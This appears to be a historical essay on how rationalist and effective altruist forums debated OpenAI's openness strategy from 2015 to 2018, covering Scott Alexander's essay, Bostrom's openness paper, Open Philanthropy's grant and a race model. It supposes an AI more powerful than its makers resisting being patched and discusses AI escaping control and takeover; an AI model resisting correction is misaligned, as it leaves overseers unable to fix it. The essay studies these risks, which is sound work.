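# How LessWrong and the EA Forum discussed OpenAI, 2015 to 2018

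## OpenAI's launch and the first LessWrong thread

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Several of its founders worried that an AI far more capable than people might escape human control, a concern that was still unusual in the technology industry. Two overlapping online communities had been writing about it for years. Rationalists, who study how to reason more accurately, gathered on LessWrong, a group blog and forum started in 2009. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, used the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Both communities had reason to welcome a well-funded lab whose co-chairs took the danger seriously. But OpenAI's first strategy was to spread AI as widely as possible, and many of their members thought this would make the danger worse. The argument began at the launch and continued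 past April 2018, when OpenAI published its Charter.

### The forums in 2015

LessWrong grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI did mathematical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Older posts call this "Friendly AI" or "the control problem".

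By late 2015 LessWrong was past its busiest years, and many of its best-known writers had moved to Facebook or their own blogs. The most prominent blog was Slate Star Codex, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. GreaterWrong (2015), a mirror of LessWrong, lists 50 posts from the launch to 23 December. Nine are notices of local meetups, and one is a reminder to people who don't usually read the site's main section that it had recently carried some worthwhile posts. The thread about OpenAI drew 49 comments, compared with 218 for a notice that one user had been banned.

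Larger discussions took place outside LessWrong. On Hacker News, the technology forum run by the startup investor Y Combinator, the announcement drew 376 comments, according to *HN Time Capsule* (2025), an archive of the forum's front pages. Alexander's essay about OpenAI, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), received 798 comments on Slate Star Codex.

Most of the vocabulary had been coined or used in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Musk had recommended it on Twitter. Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder of the period, called it the most detailed argument for a particular risk from AI but declined to endorse all of it. The New York Times, in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), credited the book with an "outsized" effect on the whole discussion.

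Two of its ideas matter most here, hard takeoff and multipolar outcomes. A hard takeoff (also "fast takeoff" or "foom") is a very fast jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability, leaving little time to correct mistakes. Alexander's example was an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. A multipolar outcome is a future with many AI systems or owners of similar power, rather than one dominant system, which Bostrom called a singleton. A hard takeoff makes a singleton likely because a project that is a few months ahead may stay ahead for good, whereas a slow takeoff gives rivals time to catch up. Whether it makes sense to give everyone AI therefore depends heavily on how fast one expects AI to improve, and people arguing about OpenAI often disagreed about that without saying so.

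### The announcement

OpenAI announced itself on Friday 11 December 2015, in the week of the field's main technical conference. *Introducing OpenAI* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015) described a nonprofit that would advance AI in whatever way was most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ilya Sutskever, a leading deep learning researcher from Google, was research director. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the president of Y Combinator, were co-chairs. Seven more researchers and engineers joined as founding members, including Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba.

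The donors included Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" their work as papers, blog posts or code, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world.

The announcement contained no plan for alignment research, though Brockman and Sutskever did write that human-level AI could do damage that was hard to imagine "if built or used incorrectly". Their remedy was to have a leading lab in place when such AI came within reach, one that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

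Copies of the mission sentence differ on whether it includes the word "safely". In the copy on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, OpenAI's founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) quoted the same wording on the day of the launch, as did MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) the day after. On the page that OpenAI (2015) now has online, the sentence ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

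The shorter version, without "safely", was already in circulation in December 2015, so the company probably didn't delete the word in some later, more commercial year. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), a news report dated 11 December, has the shorter version, and Alexander quoted it on 17 December. Somebody may have edited the page in its first days, or two versions may have been online at once.

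Safety soon returned to OpenAI's descriptions of itself. By June 2016 OpenAI (2016) gave its mission as building safe AI and spreading "AI's benefits" as widely and evenly as it could, and Fortune (2026) found similar language in the tax filings for 2016 and 2017. The more important change was from distributing AI, as OpenAI had proposed in December 2015, to distributing AI's benefits, which it could do without releasing the AI itself.

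### The interview with Steven Levy

Musk and Altman explained their reasons in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, published on Medium the same day. In the passages that Slate Star Codex and The Kurzweil Library reprinted, Musk described two schools of thought, one wanting many AIs and the other a small number. "We think probably many is good," he said, especially if each AI could act as an extension of a person's will. He argued that the best defense against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would hold an "AI superpower". Altman contrasted AI freely available to everyone with "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said it would "just be open source and useable by everyone" rather than only by, say, Google.

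Levy then asked, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Musk called the question excellent and said they had debated it quite a bit. Altman answered that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as most humans are good and together contain the bad ones. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, which might go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands with nothing to counteract it. He seems to have meant this. In an email to Musk that June, now in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he had called the distributed version of the future the one "that seems the safest".

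The analogy with human society depends on three assumptions. The AIs have to be roughly matched in strength, or the strongest one wins. Stopping an attack has to be about as easy as launching one. And each AI has to do what its owner wants, because disobedient AIs won't protect anyone, however many there are. Commenters on LessWrong challenged all three assumptions.

### The LessWrong thread

The user Baughn posted "[Link] Introducing OpenAI" at 21:54 UTC on the day of the launch. Much of the discussion was skeptical and some of it was rude, but a fair amount was better than such short comments usually are.

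The basic objection came from a commenter who doubted that OpenAI's plan would accelerate Friendly AI relative to AI as a whole. OpenAI apparently meant to do a lot of deep learning research (training large neural networks on data, the method behind most recent progress) and give the results away. If alignment takes longer to solve than building capable AI, then research that makes AI more capable leaves less time to solve alignment without helping to solve it, however public-spirited the researchers are. The same commenter added that OpenAI's people seemed not to know what they were doing. Another asked that this phrase not be used simply to mean disagreement, and the first softened it to say that the strategy "might be counterproductive".

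In the best reply, one defender argued that machine learning already had plenty of money and was probably limited by talent. Another billion dollars would then not speed it up much, and any acceleration would come from better connections between researchers and from openness, meaning the publication of papers, code or finished systems for anyone to use. If some of those connections ran through MIRI, safety research might even advance faster than the rest of the field. The defender also thought OpenAI was trying to prevent an AI race, in which developers cut back on safety for fear that a rival will finish first, so a small speedup now could be worth accepting if it prevented a much larger one later.

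This answers the worry about money fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the original objection about publishing, because the defender concedes that openness is how OpenAI would speed things up. The defender's optimism depended on a collaboration with MIRI that nobody had yet seen, and even the defender thought it was too early to tell.

Several people criticized the Dr. Evil answer directly. One imagined a villain's machine turning the planet into grey goo, and the good machines responding by turning the goo a nicer color. A more careful objection was that anyone with a capable AI could ask it how to make chemical or biological weapons or break into computer systems, that some attacks have no defense, and that defending against the others usually takes far more resources than attacking. For example, a defender has to guard every building because a bomber needs only one that is poorly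 guarded. Another commenter compared OpenAI's plan to preventing bioweapon disasters by giving everyone equal access to bioweapons, and admitted that the comparison was "not entirely fair". It is unfair because AI has many peaceful uses and can also help with defense. But the argument that attack is easier than defense doesn't depend on that comparison. Altman's remark about the good majority doesn't answer the argument either, because a few attackers could still destroy a city even if good people far outnumbered them.

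These arguments were about misuse and assumed that the AI would obey its user. Other commenters started from takeoff speed. One argued that if you don't think foom is the most likely outcome, which the commenter called a common and reasonable position, then many slightly superhuman AIs are probably safer than one. This was the strongest case for OpenAI's plan in the thread. The reply was that even then, whoever owned the most processors could run the most copies and would have the most power. Publishing code shares an AI's design but not the hardware needed to run it, so open research alone would not produce the even balance of power that Altman's answer required.

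The longest exchange concerned what a multipolar world would be like. One commenter weighed the danger of a nearly perfect superintelligence gaining so much power that its small flaws became permanent against the danger of many AIs trapped in destructive competition. The commenter thought much of the competition problem looked solvable, because researchers were making progress on how AIs could reliably cooperate. Another pointed out that cooperation among AIs doesn't help humans if none of the AIs cares about humans. A third argued that if alignment is much harder than intelligence, and many strong AIs appear at about the same time, we should expect none of them to be even close to Friendly. The first commenter accepted that cooperation between AIs with alien goals would be useless, and turned instead to a world where tens of thousands of people run AIs that pursue the values those people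 actually hold. That might turn out tolerably well, but it assumes that somebody has already solved most of the alignment problem, and the thread's pessimists expected openness to leave less time for solving it.

The same commenter thought OpenAI emphasized openness for political reasons. Without a lot of talk about sharing, the commenter argued, anyone would see a billion-dollar AI project with such famous backers as a grab for power. A mission centered on safety, or a founder from LessWrong's circles, would have made the coalition harder to assemble. If so, the public statements were weak evidence of what OpenAI would do once the technology became dangerous. A skeptic replied that a billion dollars was not much in Silicon Valley, where Apple had $200 billion in the bank.

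Another defender argued that nothing would force OpenAI to keep publishing if that looked unwise in twenty years, because it seemed likely to release its code under a permissive license such as Apache or MIT. These licenses let people build on the code without sharing what they build. The announcement fits this interpretation, since "strongly encouraged to publish" is not a promise. But Altman had told Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone," which fits it badly, and it was reasonable for critics to take him at his word. Still, OpenAI did move in the direction the defender guessed. On a later mission page, from when it had a full-time research staff of 60, OpenAI already expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private on safety grounds. The freedom to do that would also let it withhold work for profit.

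Commenters also discussed OpenAI's funding. Altman had talked so much about AI risk that one commenter had been sure he was arranging to fund MIRI. Another found it ironic that MIRI was raising money in donations of ten and twenty dollars while a fortune went to a project whose safety value was unproven. The replies were critical of MIRI. One person wrote that it was closer to a think tank than a research organization, that it had no clear agenda leading to a practical, safe AI, and that several such think tanks already existed. On this view, a lab that built things would fill an empty niche, and its founders could staff it with people they believed in.

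Another comment expanded on this argument. A donor can fund the wrong safety research for years and never find out, while a lab that builds AI systems gets measurable results, which keep it alive and attract good people. But according to the comment, OpenAI's leaders would also find safety work hard to measure. If Altman or Musk held a false belief about AI safety, no experiment could easily correct them, and they had no reliable way to tell which experts to trust.

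Some readers discussed whether to give more to MIRI. One answer was that a donation would achieve less if OpenAI did the same work as MIRI, but that MIRI would need the money sooner if OpenAI sped up AI without much thought for safety. One commenter had already raised their quarterly donation to MIRI by 5 percent of income.

### MIRI's response, and the EA Forum's

MIRI itself publicly welcomed OpenAI. Its director, Nate Soares, wrote on launch day that he had been talking with Altman and Brockman as their team came together, and that he looked forward to collaborating. He was optimistic that OpenAI's arrival would "result in promising new AI alignment research in addition to AI capabilities research" (work that makes AI systems more able). For scale, the other big news in his post was a new AI center led from Cambridge, with a $15 million grant over ten years.

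In November 2021 Soares struck out the optimistic sentence. He recalled that he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism", but had written only from the optimism. He had meant that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organization, which he hoped would also do a good amount of alignment research. People in the thread had taken comfort from his contacts with OpenAI, though he was more worried than he let on. One commenter who had little confidence in the project thought it was good that MIRI was in touch with the founders, and hoped the end would be better than the beginning.

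The EA Forum seems to have had no thread about the launch that month. *The Effective Altruism Newsletter* (2015) for 14 December, which the forum hosted, covered the Cambridge center, MIRI's fundraiser and careers in AI research, but did not mention OpenAI. It went to 6,522 subscribers, according to the archived copy from EA Newsletter (2015). Most of the comments beneath it are about whether people should downvote posts they disagree with. The January issue, from EA Newsletter (2016), linked to a Washington Post profile of Bostrom and to MIRI's explanation of its research, but did not mention OpenAI either. Commenters on both issues pointed one another to parallel discussions on Facebook. If effective altruists argued about OpenAI that December, they probably did so on Facebook or in the hundreds of comments under Alexander's essay.

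## Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?" and the replies to it

On 17 December 2015, six days after the launch, Scott Alexander criticized OpenAI's plan at length on Slate Star Codex. The head of a rival lab sent the essay to Elon Musk two weeks later, and Open Philanthropy cited it when explaining its 2017 grant to OpenAI.

### The parable and the race

H. G. Wells predicted atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and Alexander began his essay by imagining that the rich and clever people of 1920 took the prediction seriously. They fear that the first country to get the bomb will rule the world. Their physicists discover that the bomb needs uranium, which a single country could monopolize. So they invent another kind, which anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, and send instructions to every household. A slight mistake in building the new bomb destroys half the planet, and within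 a week two such mistakes have destroyed all of it.

Nobody in this story is malicious, which is the main difference between Alexander's worry and the one Steven Levy had raised by asking about Dr. Evil. Alexander wrote that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligent AI at all, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have learned to control one.

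Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and kill everyone, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving that team enough of a lead to finish first despite the delay. The lead would have to be longer than the time the safety work takes. Publishing the research cuts the lead to roughly zero, because Dr. Amoral can download the results and run them, and "the most careless person in the world" then sets the pace for everybody.

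Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) made the same argument more carefully. A control mechanism might take six months to build after the rest of the AI works, or it might make the AI run a hundred times slower. A developer with a comfortable lead could accept either handicap, but in a close race, doing so may let a less careful developer take the lead. Openness also puts more teams near the front, and only one of them has to go ahead without safeguards to create the danger. If each team independently had a one-in-twenty chance of being that reckless, the chance of at least one reckless team would be 23 percent among five teams and 92 percent among fifty.

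### Hard takeoff and difficult control

The essay's two premises are that AI will have a hard takeoff, meaning a rapid one, and that it will be difficult to control. Alexander supported the first with an argument from evolution. By his count, it took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only some tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He suspected that fairly silly things limit human intelligence, such as the width of the birth canal, which would not constrain a computer. Once researchers could build something as smart as a cow, they might reach and pass human intelligence mostly by adding simulated neurons. That would leave hardly any time in which everybody owned a useful AI and could still control it.

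Alexander thought AI would be hard to control because, as programmers complain, computers do what you tell them and not what you meant. Even after years of work by excellent engineers, Google Maps still occasionally sent people over a cliff. Google can patch its maps, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being patched. He thought people would also resist if aliens said they had meant us to eat our children and asked us to line up for the gene they had left out. He concluded that developers have to find the mistakes while the AI is weak, and that if the weak AI is public, somebody else can scale it up before they finish testing.

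Much of this argument would not apply in a slow takeoff, because rivals could catch up, engineers could test each generation before building the next, and governments could react to the first accidents. Alexander agreed that OpenAI's model made the most sense in such a world. But teams would still be racing. Publishing would still erase a careful team's lead, and if control were difficult, the careless teams would still go first, although their early failures would be smaller and more visible. Alexander also considered a fast takeoff with obedient AIs, and opposed publishing there too, because Dr. Evil could then use one to seize power before anyone responded. He never separately discussed a slow takeoff with difficult control, the case in which his critics' arguments were strongest.

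Alexander revised the essay after publication. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Slate Star Codex post seems to be the earlier version, because some of the first commenters quote phrases that now survive only there. In that version he stated that "we live in a different world" from the slow and controllable one, while in the revision he only asked what would follow if we did. He also dropped a sentence about what "most of the people thinking about AI risk believe". One commenter had compared this kind of appeal to citing Bible scholars on the divinity of Christ. But he strengthened his claim about what a hard takeoff would mean for OpenAI's strategy. He first wrote that it would make the strategy look "a lot more problematic", and later that the strategy "stops being useful" in that case.

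A commenter called Daniel thought open research was the way to find out whether AI is hard to control, including whether bugs get worse or better as programs get smarter. If OpenAI built an AI as smart as a rat and it often behaved in bad ways nobody expected, publishing that result would give everyone a reason to regulate the whole field, including private labs. Alexander replied that results from a rat-level AI might be misleading. Animals evolved a sex drive that led them to reproduce, and this worked until humans became smart enough to invent contraceptives. An AI's goals might likewise look sound until it was smart enough to satisfy them in a way nobody intended.

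Another commenter, Gbdub, pointed out that this reply conflicts with the argument about neurons. If a human mind differs in kind from a rat's, adding neurons to a rat's brain may not produce a human mind, and blue whales have not developed technology like ours despite their large brains. The two claims are compatible if size alone can produce both new abilities and new kinds of failure, but Alexander hadn't shown that it can. A third commenter identified a weakness in Daniel's proposal. A lab that finds bugs in weak AIs will fix them, and each fix will look like proof that the lab can handle the next bug.

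In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) argued that a fast takeoff was unlikely. He was promoting a petition for openness about what AI does and how it works, including open source code. He expected that the first human-level AI would need computers that only a few institutions could afford, and that the winner of the race would already be using them fairly efficiently, so neither the hardware nor the efficiency could then grow explosively. Gaining knowledge would also take time, because a system has to interact with the world to do it. His efficiency argument is doubtful, because a team can win with a wasteful program if everybody else's is worse, and then improve it quickly. His points about hardware and knowledge are better reasons to expect a delay, but they don't set a minimum length for it.

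### Who could run the code

The cost of hardware also affects the race, because Dr. Amoral would need a powerful computer. A commenter on Slate Star Codex called Ruben compared open AI to public software for breaking strong encryption, which is little use to someone without a supercomputer. Ruben suggested that perhaps only a few rich organizations could run an early superhuman AI, and that perhaps they could also afford an off switch. Another commenter answered that a single copy would be enough for a disaster, and that anyone who could build a reliable off switch would already have solved the control problem. That is right, but if hardware is expensive, the risk comes from the most careless owner of an enormous computer rather than "the most careless person in the world", and far fewer people own such computers. Hibbard added that governments could detect such projects by the resources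 they consumed, and stop them if the public demanded it.

Bostrom thought the effect of openness would depend on whether ideas or hardware were scarce in the final stage of AI development. In a model that he called too simple to be realistic, an AI requires k new ideas. A lone researcher has probability p of finding each one in a given period, and a larger group has a higher probability q. If everyone works in secret, each team must find all k ideas itself, so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. If p is 1 percent and the group has ten people, q is about 9.6 percent, and the group is nearly 900 times as likely as the lone researcher to find three ideas but only about ten times as likely to find one. When everyone shares their ideas, eventually only one is missing, and a lone researcher then has a real chance. If hardware is scarce, openness instead favors whoever can buy the most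 of it.

Other commenters thought Alexander had exaggerated how much OpenAI would change. An academic AI researcher who knew many of the people involved expected OpenAI to do ordinary research and publish it as Google, Facebook and the universities already did. A commenter called Murphy said a classmate had used published papers to write a translation program that scored only a few points below Google Translate. Alexander told Murphy the point was "well-taken", but he was worried that the people most concerned about safety had decided to make superintelligent AI open source. Few people on either side thought that publishing a translation program in 2015 was dangerous, so the disagreement was about whether OpenAI would ever stop publishing its work.

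### Concentrated power

Alexander considered the futures that OpenAI might be trying to prevent and found none that justified the risk. He argued that Apple and Google had outcompeted Microsoft even though it once dominated personal computing, and that the poor would get AI too because software costs almost nothing to copy. If a company became too powerful, he expected the government to break it up. Only an AI that could defeat the US military before anyone noticed would escape this check, but that would imply a fast takeoff, in which spreading AI around doesn't help. Of a secret takeover by a large company, he wrote, "So Google takes over the world? Fine." He would have preferred constitutional government, but he did not think its loss was on the same scale as human extinction.

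The argument about the military is clever and mostly holds. The other arguments require a government that is competent, independent and well-meaning. A commenter, Chris, pointed out that the US government might build a powerful AI and misuse it, and that nobody regulates the US government. Hibbard thought AI was ideal for regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that oversees it, because the technology would be so hard for outsiders to understand. He feared AIs that slipped commercial and political persuasion into everyday conversation.

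Hibbard also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. He gave the example of Volkswagen, which could lie about its emissions software because the code was a trade secret. The complaint is fair, since Alexander had just stipulated that Dr. Good was good. But it supports letting outsiders inspect an AI, which doesn't require giving everyone a working copy. Hibbard also expected a few large AIs, whose intelligence would earn money that bought more intelligence, rather than the many evenly matched ones Altman pictured.

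Bostrom took concentrated power more seriously than Alexander had. Besides the control problem, he described a "political problem" of getting whoever controls advanced AI to use it for the common good. He granted that openness helps with this because it makes a small group less likely to keep all the benefits. But he doubted that having many AIs would protect people because they would hold one another in check. He argued that labs that share code will build similar systems, which may all have the same flaw, and that competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species.

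Bostrom judged that a closer race was bad on balance from the standpoint of someone whose priority is to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably disagree, because faster progress might bring superintelligence in time to extend those people's lives, and a close race makes it more likely that they share in the benefits.

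### What to publish, and when

In the short term, Bostrom favored almost any kind of openness. Publishing spreads useful techniques at little cost, and it helps labs hire, because good researchers want their peers to see their work. If dangerous AI was still far off, most of what a lab published in 2016 would have spread by the time it arrived anyway. The harm comes late, when publishing narrows the gap between competing labs, so a lab could start open and stop publishing later. Chris had suggested much the same to Alexander, saying to publish for now and stop if a fast takeoff starts to look likely. One respondent doubted that the people with power would stop.

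Rivals have less reason to cut corners if they are sure that they will share in the benefits of AI even when they lose. A lab that can close whenever it likes can't give them that assurance, so, as Bostrom pointed out, it gives up one of the main reasons for being open.

His answer also depended on what a lab was open about. He thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good. He generally welcomed openness about goals, plans and governance because it builds trust. He saw openness about capabilities as mixed, because it helps society prepare but may also intensify the race.

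Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute that August, reduced these categories to strategic and technical information, then subdivided the technical part. She argued that papers and data are fairly safe to release because it is hard to reconstruct a working system from them. Releasing all the code for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human abilities in every area, would be "extremely unsafe" because anyone with enough computing power could run it. She also thought it would be a mistake to release no code. A lab might publish the objective function, which defines the system's goal, and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it.

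Outsiders could then check an AI's aims without being able to build it, which would meet part of Hibbard's demand. This would reassure them less if Alexander was right about programs, because they might read the objective and miss the same mistake as the people who wrote it. Krakovna wanted the leading companies to agree on joint guidelines, though she conceded it would be hard to verify what they actually shared.

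### What the founders wrote to each other

Alexander ended by guessing that OpenAI was "an act of desperation", a gamble by Dr. Good to get ahead with help from academics and open-source programmers. People in the field had told him that competition was heating up. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* partly support his guess. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. On launch day, Musk told the new team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

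He also hoped that OpenAI's leaders had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly, and they had at least sketched one. In June 2015 Altman expected "an ongoing conversation" about what to open-source and what to keep back, and Musk agreed. In October, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman proposed a Safety Board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. On 20 November he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk objected to other parts of the plan but didn't mention this rule. The email shows that Altman intended to adopt it, but not whether OpenAI did.

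Less than three weeks later, the two men exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening, which are in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. Both drafts promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible", and neither mentioned consent or danger. Musk wrote that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent".

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket and to warn that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might be "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The copies released in 2024 hide Hassabis's name, but a document from the 2026 trial, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), shows it.

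Hassabis had a stake in the question. OpenAI existed largely to compete with his lab, DeepMind, which stood to keep its lead if nobody shared anything, though it could also have used whatever OpenAI gave away. His stake doesn't make the argument any worse. Bostrom thanked him and DeepMind's other two founders, among others, for comments on the openness paper.

Sutskever summarized the argument accurately without disputing it, and added that the unscrupulous builder would need an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He said it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came nearer, because the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

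OpenAI (2024) published this exchange after Musk sued, to show that he had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing AGI. The exchange does show that, but the quotation in the post's main text stops just before the remark about recruitment. James Babcock, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, suspected in 2015 that OpenAI was playing down danger to avoid putting off the researchers it needed to hire. Recruitment clearly shaped what the founders said about openness, though the emails don't prove Babcock's suspicion.

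Sutskever's plan only partly answers Alexander. It works if a lab can tell when it is getting close to superintelligence, but in a hard takeoff the lab might have just a few weeks' warning, and years of its work would already be public. The plan does answer the accusation that OpenAI meant to give away a finished superintelligence, but Sutskever gave that answer in private.

By March the founders were ready to give a version of it to the press. A fact checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, and Brockman sent Musk a proposed reply, now in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits. Musk replied, "Sounds good".

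The founders themselves doubted the permanent openness that Alexander attacked, some of them before he wrote his essay. But Altman had described that policy to Levy, and readers in December 2015 could not have known about the second key. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI formally said it expected to publish less as safety concerns grew. It still had to settle who would decide when to become less open, an awkward question for a lab founded to prevent a few people from controlling AI. Altman's October 2015 plan would have made him and Musk the first two members of the Safety Board.

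## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant and Ben Hoffman's objections

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI and took a seat on its board. Until then, rationalists and effective altruists had mostly argued about whether OpenAI's founders had a good plan. After the grant, they also argued about whether their largest funder should be helping OpenAI.

### The grant

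Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasoning because the grant was large and unusual. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had answered with this proposal.

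Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good in itself, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to one of the few companies or industry labs that employed top researchers and were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the world. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It also forecast that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group that worked only on reducing risk, and it was right about OpenAI's importance.

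Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He would argue for alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", for analysis of future policy problems, and for good basic research. The published terms did not limit what OpenAI could publish or how fast it could go.

Open Philanthropy admitted it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely. It thought this might reduce or increase the danger, and might increase it if, for example, labs needed to keep major breakthroughs secure. OpenAI had since moved closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and the funder was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". It expected there might be other disagreements, and saw the two organizations' different assumptions as a reason to work together.

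It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisors to pick OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates.

Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 the year before, one-sixtieth of OpenAI's grant. That followed a demanding review, in which Open Philanthropy's advisors and eight outside academics read MIRI's papers and a staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand its research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that the papers amounted to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years, and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year. For OpenAI, it described office visits and conversations with many people, but no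 comparable review of the research.

The difference makes some sense, because Open Philanthropy was paying OpenAI mainly for influence and MIRI for research. MIRI was also small, with a total budget of about $2 million a year, and it said it would spend anything much beyond $4 million on prizes. Amodei and Christiano were among the advisors who reviewed MIRI's papers, which looks awkward, but Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of them about MIRI's work.

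That October, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced another $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, which was still only an eighth of OpenAI's grant. A machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy respected had been very impressed by MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

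Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's approach as "hits-based giving" in a talk that June, published by GiveWell (2017), the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy had just separated. Under this approach, nine out of ten grants might achieve nothing, but the tenth could do enough good to more than justify all ten. This works if a failed grant loses only the money, but Open Philanthropy's critics thought the OpenAI grant could do serious harm.

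### Hoffman's dilemma

The best-known critic was Ben Hoffman, who published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on his blog and on LessWrong in April 2017. He argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was leading toward superintelligence.

If it was, OpenAI was eroding the lead that would have let DeepMind stop and check its work, and was helping less careful competitors by publishing its research, as Alexander had warned. Hoffman added that even two well-meaning teams could frighten each other into rushing, because each trusts itself more than the other.

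Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research was not leading toward superintelligence. In that case, he argued, publishing it was good for the world, but calling it a route to safe superintelligence drew money and people away from work on making superintelligence safe. He pointed out that the grant was bigger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's research group at Oxford) and two other AI safety organizations combined, and that it would take up a good deal of Karnofsky's time. He also worried that newcomers who wanted to work on alignment would find a famous lab that mostly did other research.

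*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already provided a mathematical model of the race that Hoffman described in words. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some number µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

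Suppose there are two teams, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows either team's capability. If both are completely careful, each has a 50 percent chance of building a safe AI first. If one team lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises to 51 percent and the chance that its AI is safe falls to 99 percent. Its chance of a safe win is then 50.5 percent, a slight improvement, so it lowers its safety. The other team reasons the same way. They stop only when s has fallen to one half, because a further cut would no longer improve a team's chance of a safe win. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all wins are disasters, so each team's chance of a safe win has dropped from 50 percent to 25. Both would be better off if both were careful, but neither gains by being careful alone.

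In general the teams settle on s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or on complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. With µ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

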